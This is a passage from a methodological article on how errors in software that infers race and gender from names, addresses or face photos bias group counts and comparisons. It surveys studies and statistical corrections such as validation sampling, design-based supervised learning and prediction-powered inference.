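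Errors in race labels also varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, though the paper contradicts itself about which direction applies to which group. A study of how class background affects Black and Indian academics would therefore have differential error that no single adjustment could correct for both groups.

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found differential error large enough to widen a gap between groups. They used the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their race. The software predicted race from each voter's surname, party and census tract, a small area for which the government publishes statistics. It misclassified about 15% of all voters in each state, but about a third of Black voters.

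Many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Johnson and Brown, so the software relies heavily on who lives nearby. It tends to label Black voters in mostly White areas as White. Those areas are often richer, so the error rate rises with an area's income. The software mislabelled about half of Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest tracts.

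The table shows how this changed the comparison of Black and White voters in North Carolina:

| | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Tract income, White voters | $62,002 | $62,273 |
| Tract income, Black voters | $48,435 | $41,193 |
| Gap in tract income | $13,567 | $21,080 |
| Gap in home value | $46,922 | $64,033 |

The errors widened the measured income gap by 55%. If the software had made the same number of errors at random, the gap would have shrunk to roughly $9,000. The errors barely changed the White average because there were so many White voters, but they lowered the Black average a great deal because the Black voters left out of it were the better-off ones.

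Argyle and Barber report an even larger distortion for turnout in the 2016 election. The gap between White and Black turnout was 4 percentage points with self-reported race and 30 points with inferred race. Some of this distortion arose because they divided the number of voters with each label by the census count of eligible people, so each Black voter whom the software failed to label as Black lowered the estimate of Black turnout. The income figures are therefore better evidence of how misclassification affects comparisons of averages.

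### Separating the two effects

Xin and colleagues measured the mixing of groups separately from the effect of differential error. They used software to infer race from first name, surname and address for 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. The software was right for 81% of them. They then gave each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in that ZIP code.

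To isolate mixing, they replaced every voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, and compared the new figures by inferred race. Within each true group, everyone then has the same premium, so errors can't be related to it. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters:

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
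| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone shrank the Black–White gap by 36%. The attenuation formula for two groups predicts a similar gap, $1.59. With the real premiums, however, the measured gap was 29% larger than the true one. White voters whom the software labelled Black tended to live in areas with many Black residents, where premiums were higher, and Black voters whom it labelled White tended to live in areas where they were lower. For Hispanic and Asian voters, this geographic pattern was too weak to cancel the shrinkage.

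Even after adjustment for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was about 30% too large with inferred race ($2.27, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race). The adjusted gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were nearly right.

Differential error is unusually likely in this study because the label and the outcome both depend on where a person lives. The premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, and the software uses the address. A face classifier doesn't use addresses. The nearest equivalent would be a study of how people respond to a profile picture, in which the picture determines the label and also affects the response.

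*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), which examined mortgage data, helps explain why misclassification can make a disparity look either too large or too small. It distinguishes outcomes that differ between places from outcomes that differ between racial groups in the same place. The direction of the error depends on how the two combine. In the example with blurry pictures, the kind of picture plays the role of place, and its effect works against the real difference between women and men.

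### Whether the most accurate tool gives the best comparison

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of imputing race on 267,212 pandemic loans to American businesses whose owners had reported their race. They looked at racial gaps in whether the loan came from a "fintech", a mostly online lender. Some methods overstated the gaps, others understated them, and three reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian owners.

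Classification accuracy was a poor guide to how well a method estimated the gaps between groups. The method with the best overall classification scores, which used first name, surname and location, overstated the Hispanic–White gap by more than 40% and got the direction of the Black–Hispanic gap wrong. NamePrism, a name classifier, was the worst at identifying Black owners but came closest to the true Black–Hispanic and Black–Asian gaps, probably because its errors happened to offset each other. Researchers could not count on that happening in another dataset.

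Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also cite a contrary result from a 2022 study of ride-hailing data, in which Rieke and colleagues found that inferred race reliably showed the correct direction of racial disparities. Reversals are possible, then, but far from inevitable. They are most likely when the true gap is small, as in the row of the follower example where men lead by 20.

### Tests with face labels

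No known study appears to repeat a published Face++ finding with self-reported or hand-coded demographics. The closest is *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, in which Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied small-business lending and labelled faces as Black or non-Black. They matched loan applicants to their LinkedIn pictures and trained a classifier on about 170,000 photos of company founders. It was 91% accurate on founders who were not in the training data. They then checked every applicant's picture by hand, using the rest of the LinkedIn profile if the photo wasn't enough.

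Both a face label and self-reported race were available for 22,618 borrowers in the pandemic loan programme. The face label's correlation with self-reported race was 0.87, compared with 0.37 for a label based on surname and address. If two yes-or-no labels are about equally common, the attenuation factor (the share of the true gap that remains in the measured gap) is close to their correlation. Here the factor is about 0.85, so a racial gap measured from these face labels would be about 15% too small if the errors were unrelated to the outcome.

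Greenwald and colleagues also examined which borrowers the surname-and-address method got wrong, and found that it missed more Black borrowers in richer and better-educated areas. The results were very similar whether they took the face label or self-reported race as the truth.

The work of Greenwald and colleagues gives limited support to studies that used Face++, because the hand check probably removed many of the software's errors. Greenwald and colleagues mention that very bright light can cause software to misclassify Black applicants, and that very dim light can cause it to misclassify White applicants. They also screened out typically South Asian names because the software often classified South Asians as Black. A researcher with a million Twitter pictures can't check them all by hand, and most of those pictures are less clear than a LinkedIn portrait.

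Their main result uses race labels based on faces to judge labels inferred from surname and address. On Lendio, an online loan marketplace, lenders approved 6.2% of applications from people who looked Black and 8.5% of the rest, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With race inferred from surname and address, the gap was only 1.3 points. Lendio had no data on self-reported race, so nobody can check the 2.3-point gap against it.

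The approval rates for each combination of labels show what kind of error this was:

| Race in the photo | Surname and address: Black | Surname and address: non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Non-Black | 8.7% | 8.5% |

If errors were unrelated to approval, the two figures in each row would be equal. They are nearly equal for non-Black applicants and differ by about one point for Black applicants. Most of the reduction in the approval gap therefore comes from errors that mix the two groups regardless of approval. The same kind of method enlarged the gap in neighbourhood income but shrank the gap in loan approvals, because its errors are closely tied to where people live and only loosely to whether a lender approves them.

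With face labels, the risk of differential error depends on how closely the outcome is tied to the picture. Numbers of followers, replies, bookings and sales all depend partly on how someone looks in a photo, so the risk is serious for Messias and colleagues' ranking of users by followers. It is probably lower for an outcome such as whether someone tweets about a flu vaccine, though age could still link the errors to the outcome if the software makes more mistakes on older faces and older people tweet more about vaccines.

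## How to measure and correct the error

The most reliable way to measure a classifier's errors is to compare its labels with reference labels for some of the study's own photos. A few hundred accounts with both labels form a validation sample. This sample gives error rates for the people in the study, so researchers don't have to assume that Face++ has the same error rates for Twitter users as for members of parliament. They can then use the sample to correct the study's counts and comparisons. This works even if the service no longer exists, as long as they kept the photos and labels.

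### Drawing the validation sample

The number of people to check depends on the error rate and on how precisely a researcher wants to know it. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of three percentage points either way:

> people needed = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²
>
> 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² = about 385

Measuring an error rate near 30% with the same margin requires about 900 people. These sample sizes apply to each subgroup separately. If Black women are 7.13% of users, a simple random sample needs about 5,400 photos to include 385 of them.

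Sampling by assigned label takes far fewer photos:

1. Keep the software's output for every account, including those in which it found no face.
2. Sort the accounts by label, with a separate pile for accounts without one.
3. Draw accounts at random from every pile, and record each account's chance of selection.
4. Obtain reference labels that fit the research question (users' own answers for identity, annotators' judgements for appearance). Annotators should not see the software's label.
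5. When calculating error rates, weight each account by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Checking accounts under every label matters because the women whom the software mislabelled are among the accounts labelled male. A researcher who checks only accounts labelled female learns how often that label is correct, but not how many women the software missed.

Suppose a researcher checks 400 of the 107,827 users labelled as Black women in Messias and colleagues' data, and 400 of the 130,954 labelled as Black men. Suppose also that the race labels are right, and that 396 of the first 400 and 92 of the second 400 are women.

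> women labelled female: 107,827 × 396 ÷ 400 = 106,749
>
> women labelled male: 130,954 × 92 ÷ 400 = 30,119
>
> recall for women: 106,749 ÷ (106,749 + 30,119) = 78%

Without the weights, recall would be 396 ÷ 488, or 81%. The difference is small here only because the two piles are similar in size.

Race errors are harder to measure because the Black women whom the software labelled White or Asian are scattered through a very large group. If Face++ gave 10% of Black women another race, these women would make up less than 1% of that group, and a check of 400 people from it would find about three of them. With so few found, the share of Black women with the wrong race label could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%. A thorough check of race labels therefore needs many more photos from the largest groups, even though nearly all of their labels will be correct.

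A study that compares two sets of users should draw its validation sample from both. For example, the most-followed 1% may have better pictures than everyone else, and a validation sample of ordinary users wouldn't show whether the software made fewer mistakes on the top 1%.

### Correcting a count

In the example above, 45.2% of users were labelled female. The check implies that 136,868 of the 238,781 users, or 57.3%, are women, plus or minus 2.3 points. Checking 800 users at random and ignoring the software would give a margin of 3.4 points, so the labels are useful even though many are wrong. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the people labelled male, so checking 670 of them and 130 of those labelled female would reduce the margin to 1.9 points.

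A label's precision depends on the mix of people being classified, so this method works only for the accounts from which the researcher drew the sample. A researcher who has to use error rates measured elsewhere needs the misclassification matrix instead.

Error rates estimated from a few hundred people are uncertain, and so is any count corrected with them. If p is the corrected share of women and "false-female rate" is the share of men labelled female, then:

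> variance of p ≈ [variance of the measured share + p² × variance of recall + (1 − p)² × variance of the false-female rate] ÷ (recall − false-female rate)²

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% on a validation sample of 385 women and a false-female rate of 1% on a sample of 385 men. The corrected share of women is then 55.9%, up from the measured 45.2%. The measured share has a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points because it comes from more than 200,000 users, but the corrected share has a margin of 2.9 points. With 50 women and 50 men in the validation sample, that margin would be 8 points.

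With several categories, the interval is easier to compute by resampling. A computer draws a new validation sample at random from the original one, with replacement, then estimates the matrix again and corrects the counts. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval to report. Corrected shares below 0% or above 100% can also be a sign that the validation sample is too small.

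### Correcting a comparison

Most studies measure how groups behave as well as how large they are. With two groups, if the errors are unrelated to the behaviour, dividing the measured gap by the attenuation factor is enough to correct it. Otherwise, that correction can make the estimate less accurate, as it would if the software mislabelled mainly the less popular women.

Researchers can use the validation sample to help detect this by checking whether the women labelled male have fewer followers than the women labelled female. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend a formal version of this test before choosing a correction. But the test can easily miss a problem, because follower numbers vary enormously and the mislabelled group may be small. If 10% of 385 women have the wrong label, the test compares about 38 women with the rest. A correction that works whether or not the errors are related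 to follower numbers is therefore safer.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four methods on simulated data, with 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had reference labels. The table gives their results for a classifier whose label serves as a predictor, as gender and race usually do:

| Method | How it works | Errors unrelated to outcome | Errors related to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Predicts the true category from the label and other variables | Works | Fails |
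| Multiple imputation | Fills in the missing true categories many times and pools the results | Works | Works, but less precise |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Plugs in summary error rates, such as precision | Fails | Fails |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Models the errors and the outcome together | Works | Works |

The last method, their own, includes each unchecked person twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and weights the two versions by how probable each is given the person's label, outcome and other data. It also worked when the label was the outcome. The simulated classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate, which suggests that even poor labels can be useful after correction. Without correction, errors related to the outcome reversed the direction of the effect.

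The good results depend on a correct model of the errors. The correction can fail if photo quality affects both the labels and the number of followers but the researcher leaves it out of the model. The simulations also treated the reference labels as perfect. Pseudo-likelihood needs only published error rates, but it ignores the uncertainty in those rates and so overstates the precision of its estimates.

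#### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoid having to model the errors correctly. Their method, design-based supervised learning, requires the researcher to choose the reference cases at random with known probabilities, and every case must have some chance of selection. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into several parts.
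2. For each part, use the reference labels in the other parts to train a model that predicts the true category from the software's label and other variables.
3. Give each case a corrected value: its prediction, plus, if it has a reference label, (reference label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection.
4. Use the corrected values in the analysis.

Suppose the researcher checks 100 of 10,000 accounts, so that each has a 1% chance of selection, and the model gives one account holder a 0.9 probability of being a woman. If nobody checks the account, its value is 0.9. If a check finds a woman, the value is 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or 10.9. If it finds a man, the value is 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or −89.1. These values aren't meaningful for individuals because each checked account represents a hundred. If the researcher checks ten people with a 0.9 probability and nine are women, their values average 0.9. If only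 seven are women, the average is −19.1, which lowers the total to offset the unchecked people whose 0.9 was too high.

The method therefore gives unbiased results in large samples, however inaccurate the software is. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, a problem that the correction solved.

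They also tested the method on collections of about 500 texts that a language model had labelled, using 100 reference labels each. These are two of the results:

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias without correction | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
| Bias after correction | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Typical error, reference labels alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
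| Typical error, both kinds of label | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

For misinformation, adding the machine labels helped about as much as adding 35 reference labels. For toxicity, it gave almost no benefit but did no harm.

The 2023 version corrects a label only when it is the outcome. This still covers questions where the researcher wants to explain group membership, such as who is in the most-followed 1%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes how to use the method when the label is a predictor. It also proposes an alternative that needs three or more imperfect labels but no reference labels. Such methods usually assume that the labels have unrelated errors. Face classifiers fit this assumption poorly, since all three services in the 2017 audit did worst on darker-skinned women.

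Reference labels can also be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) treats annotators' labels, like machine labels, as imperfect evidence and relies on a smaller, randomly chosen set of audited cases. In its simulations, estimates from machine labels alone were off by 6 to 14 points, and none of their confidence intervals, which were only about half a point wide, contained the true value.

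#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a closely related idea. For a group's share, the formula is:

> corrected share = share in the full sample according to the software + (true share in the validation sample − share in the validation sample according to the software)

If the software labels 45.8% of a random validation sample female when 57.0% are women, its estimate for the sample is 11.2 percentage points too low. If it labels 45.2% of all users female, adding 11.2 points gives a corrected share of 56.4%. The same method works for averages and regression coefficients, and it requires no assumption about how the software errs. The checked and unchecked cases must come from the same population, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out. A validation sample of celebrities would not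 meet this condition.

Bad software labels can make the result less precise than using the reference labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by adjusting how much weight the software's labels get. Without that correction, small groups reach this point at lower error rates. If women are half of the sample and the errors balance, the original method stops helping when a quarter of the gender labels are wrong. For a group that makes up 7% of users, it stops helping when the software wrongly includes or excludes about 6.6% of all users. With the original method, a classifier that is 93% accurate at identifying Black women could therefore be no help in counting them.

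Researchers don't have to program any of this themselves. TeBlunthuis and colleagues released the R package misclassificationmodels, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives worked examples using two other packages, dsl and ppi_py.

### Why hard labels miscount small groups

Some classifiers calculate a probability for each category and then report only the most likely one. This can distort counts even if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that among people with a 30% probability of being Black, 30% really are. Here is an invented example with 1,000 users:

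| Users | Probability of being Black | Black users expected | Users labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 0 |
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 0 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 192 | 100 |

Adding up the probabilities gives the correct total, 192. Counting the hard labels gives only 100, mainly because everyone in the second row is more likely to belong to another group.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, measured this effect in a commercial voter file that infers race from information such as names and addresses. They compared its labels with the self-reported race of 6.4 million voters in North Carolina. The hard labels counted 28.2% fewer Black voters than the voters' own answers did. The table separates the part that comes from wrong probabilities from the part that comes from converting them into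 hard labels, both as a percentage of the group's true size:

| Group | Wrong probabilities | Hard labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −16.3 | −11.9 | −28.2 |
| Asian | +10.8 | −30.9 | −20.1 |
| Native American | +64.4 | −96.7 | −32.8 |

(The last row is half a point out in the original.)

Hard labelling reduced the estimated share of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. It increased that share in Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, because hard labels overcount whichever group is most common. Dong and colleagues also proved that, for a calibrated classifier, this bias can be as large as the classifier's average error but no larger. A more accurate classifier therefore has a lower maximum bias, but only a perfect one is certain to have none.

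They advise using the probabilities where possible, but the table suggests checking them first. Adding up the probabilities would have overcounted Native American voters by 64%, a larger error than the 33% undercount from the hard labels. A validation sample can show whether the probabilities are accurate and, if not, how to adjust them.

For tasks that need one label per person, Dong and colleagues assign all the labels together, so that the group totals match the sums of the probabilities. This cut the combined error in the groups' shares from 15.0 to 7.4 points and lowered individual accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Assigning labels at random according to the probabilities gave equally good totals but lowered accuracy to 77.6%.

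Calibrated probabilities help less with comparisons of behaviour. A researcher could weight each user's posts by the probability that the user is Black. But if Black and White users with the same probability post at different rates, the weighted averages will mix the two groups and usually understate the difference between them. Dong and colleagues recovered the correct turnout figures from probabilities when they extended Argyle and Barber's analysis, but those figures depend on counts of voters, which probabilities can correct.

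This remedy can't be used with a service that returns only a label. One confidence score is enough for two categories, since a calibrated 80% for "female" leaves 20% for "male". It isn't enough for race, because if Face++ reported "White" with a confidence of 60, the other 40% could be split between Black and Asian in any proportion. Without any scores, the researcher has to use a validation sample to estimate one average probability for each label, such as 77% for everyone labelled male.

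General-purpose AI models can also return a probability for each category, not just a single label, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping these probabilities makes regressions that combine machine and human labels more precise. The team that had Gemini assign one race to each of 45,000 generated faces might therefore have benefited from asking for probabilities, if these were calibrated.

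### Discarding uncertain faces

Another common remedy is to keep only the labels the software assigns with high confidence. Dong and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 80%, which removed 32.1% of the voters. Accuracy among the rest rose from 84.4% to 92.8%, but the combined error in the groups' shares more than doubled, from 15.0 to 35.2 points, because the threshold disproportionately removed voters of colour. A 2024 preprint of the study reports that excluding voters whom the voter file's vendor had left unlabelled also made the sample less diverse.

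A threshold can still help with a comparison. In the invented example of sharp and blurry profile pictures, discarding every blurry picture would remove the false gap between women and men. But it would also raise each group's average from 150 followers to 200 and hide any real gender difference that existed only among people with blurry pictures.

Sending a random share of the low-confidence faces to annotators is better than discarding them all. These faces then form another stratum of the validation sample, and the study can still describe its whole target population.

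### Correcting an audit of advertising

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) wanted to know whether a platform such as Facebook shows job ads to fewer Black people. The auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, half Black and half White, and compares the share of Black people among those who saw each ad. Because both ads face the same competition and the same users, a difference points to the platform's algorithm. Nobody can check the race of individual viewers, because the platform reports only totals and in most US states the auditor has to infer race when building the audience.

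Software that predicted race from names and locations made many errors when tested on 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it rated at least 50% likely to be Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it classified as White, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

Suppose the platform shows the first ad to Black users 15% less often than normal and to White users 15% more often, and shows the second ad to both groups equally. With correct labels, 42.5% of the people who saw the first ad would be Black, compared with 50% for the second, a gap of 7.5 points. With the inferred labels, and counting the other groups as White, the gap shrinks to about 2.5 points. Imana and colleagues prove that in their model such labeling errors always shrink the gap and never create one when the platform treats both groups equally.

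The correction uses the known error rates and the platform's totals to solve for how often the platform shows the ad and how strongly it favours one group. It then calculates how many Black and White people actually saw each ad. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each ad, the corrected test detected bias that the uncorrected test missed when the platform showed the ad to Black users between 8% and 26% less often than normal.

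The correction is more convincing for estimating the size of a bias than for detecting one. It magnifies chance differences along with real ones, but the significance test treats the corrected numbers as if the platform had reported them. False alarms should therefore be more common than the 5% the test is meant to allow. The uncorrected test doesn't have this problem, because labelling errors can't create a gap on their own, but it needs a larger audience to detect a real one. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not the uncertainty in the error rates.

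They also found that raising the threshold from 50% to 70% lowered the share of White people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. However, the stricter threshold leaves a smaller pool of people to choose from and excludes anyone whose name is a weak indicator of race.

### Testing the make-up of a face dataset

*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) applies a test that accounts for classifier error to collections of faces used to train AI. The test checks, for example, whether a collection is half female, or whether its women and men have the same mix of skin types. The researchers tried it on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photos of celebrities. They used FairFace to label gender and age, and trained their own classifier to label skin type. The skin-type classifier was right for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrity photos.

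To allow for the errors, the test replaces some of the software's labels with random ones. If the classifier is 90% accurate on gender, the test replaces 10% of the labels with coin tosses, because the collection is supposed to be half female. It then checks whether the remaining imbalance is statistically significant, repeats the whole process several times, and takes the median result. A similar procedure that shuffles labels between women and men tests whether the two groups have the same mix of ages and skin types.

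Allowing for error changed many of the results. In 135 tests of whether a collection matched its target, the error-aware version found no significant difference in 20, compared with six for the ordinary version. In 126 comparisons of women with men, it changed 88 results, 84 of them towards finding less of a difference. Lafargue and colleagues say they prefer a tolerant test because they don't want false alarms to put people off using it.

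That tolerance is a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination. The procedure also doesn't correct errors that run in one direction. Suppose half the faces in a large collection are female, and the software mislabels a fifth of the women but none of the men. It is then 90% accurate and reports 40% women. Replacing a tenth of the labels with coin tosses raises the figure to only 41%, so the collection still fails the test even though it is balanced. Correcting the figure with a misclassification matrix would bring it back to 50%. The team could estimate the matrix from its validation set of 100 to 1,000 hand-labelled faces.

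### Whether the classifier is worth using

All of these corrections need reference labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling a sample by hand before deciding whether to use the software. If the sample answers the research question, the researcher doesn't need the software. Otherwise, the researcher can reuse the same labels to correct the software's errors.

Hand-labelling is often enough for large groups. A random sample of 1,000 accounts gives the share of women to within about three points, however large the platform is. With three annotators per account, as in the #BlackLivesMatter study, that takes 3,000 judgements. But the same sample contains only about 71 Black women, too few for most comparisons. Finding 385 Black women by random sampling would take about 16,000 judgements, while annotating 800 accounts chosen by their classifier labels takes 2,400.

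The more closely the software's labels follow the reference labels, the more they improve an estimate of a group's share. With a very large unchecked sample and a method that weights the labels well, each reference label is as informative as 1 ÷ (1 − r²) reference labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the software's labels and the reference labels. For the face labels that Greenwald and colleagues had partly corrected by hand, r was 0.87, so 800 reference labels would be about as informative as 3,300 used alone. For their labels based on surname and address, r was 0.37, so 800 would be about as informative as only 930. A team can measure r in a small pilot before paying to label a million photos.

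Asking users is the only direct way to learn how they identify, and it also reaches people whose profile picture doesn't show their face. It takes more work per answer, since researchers would need to send 8,000 invitations to get 800 replies if one person in ten responded. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Nonresponse violates the main condition of design-based correction, because researchers know whom they invited but not how likely each person was to answer. Annotators can label nearly every account in a random sample, but only by how the person appears to them. For a study of how passengers treat drivers, perceived identity is the right label, and it takes less work to collect. For a study of whether Black women are missing from a platform, a smaller survey with a good response rate is probably more useful than a large sample of labeled faces.
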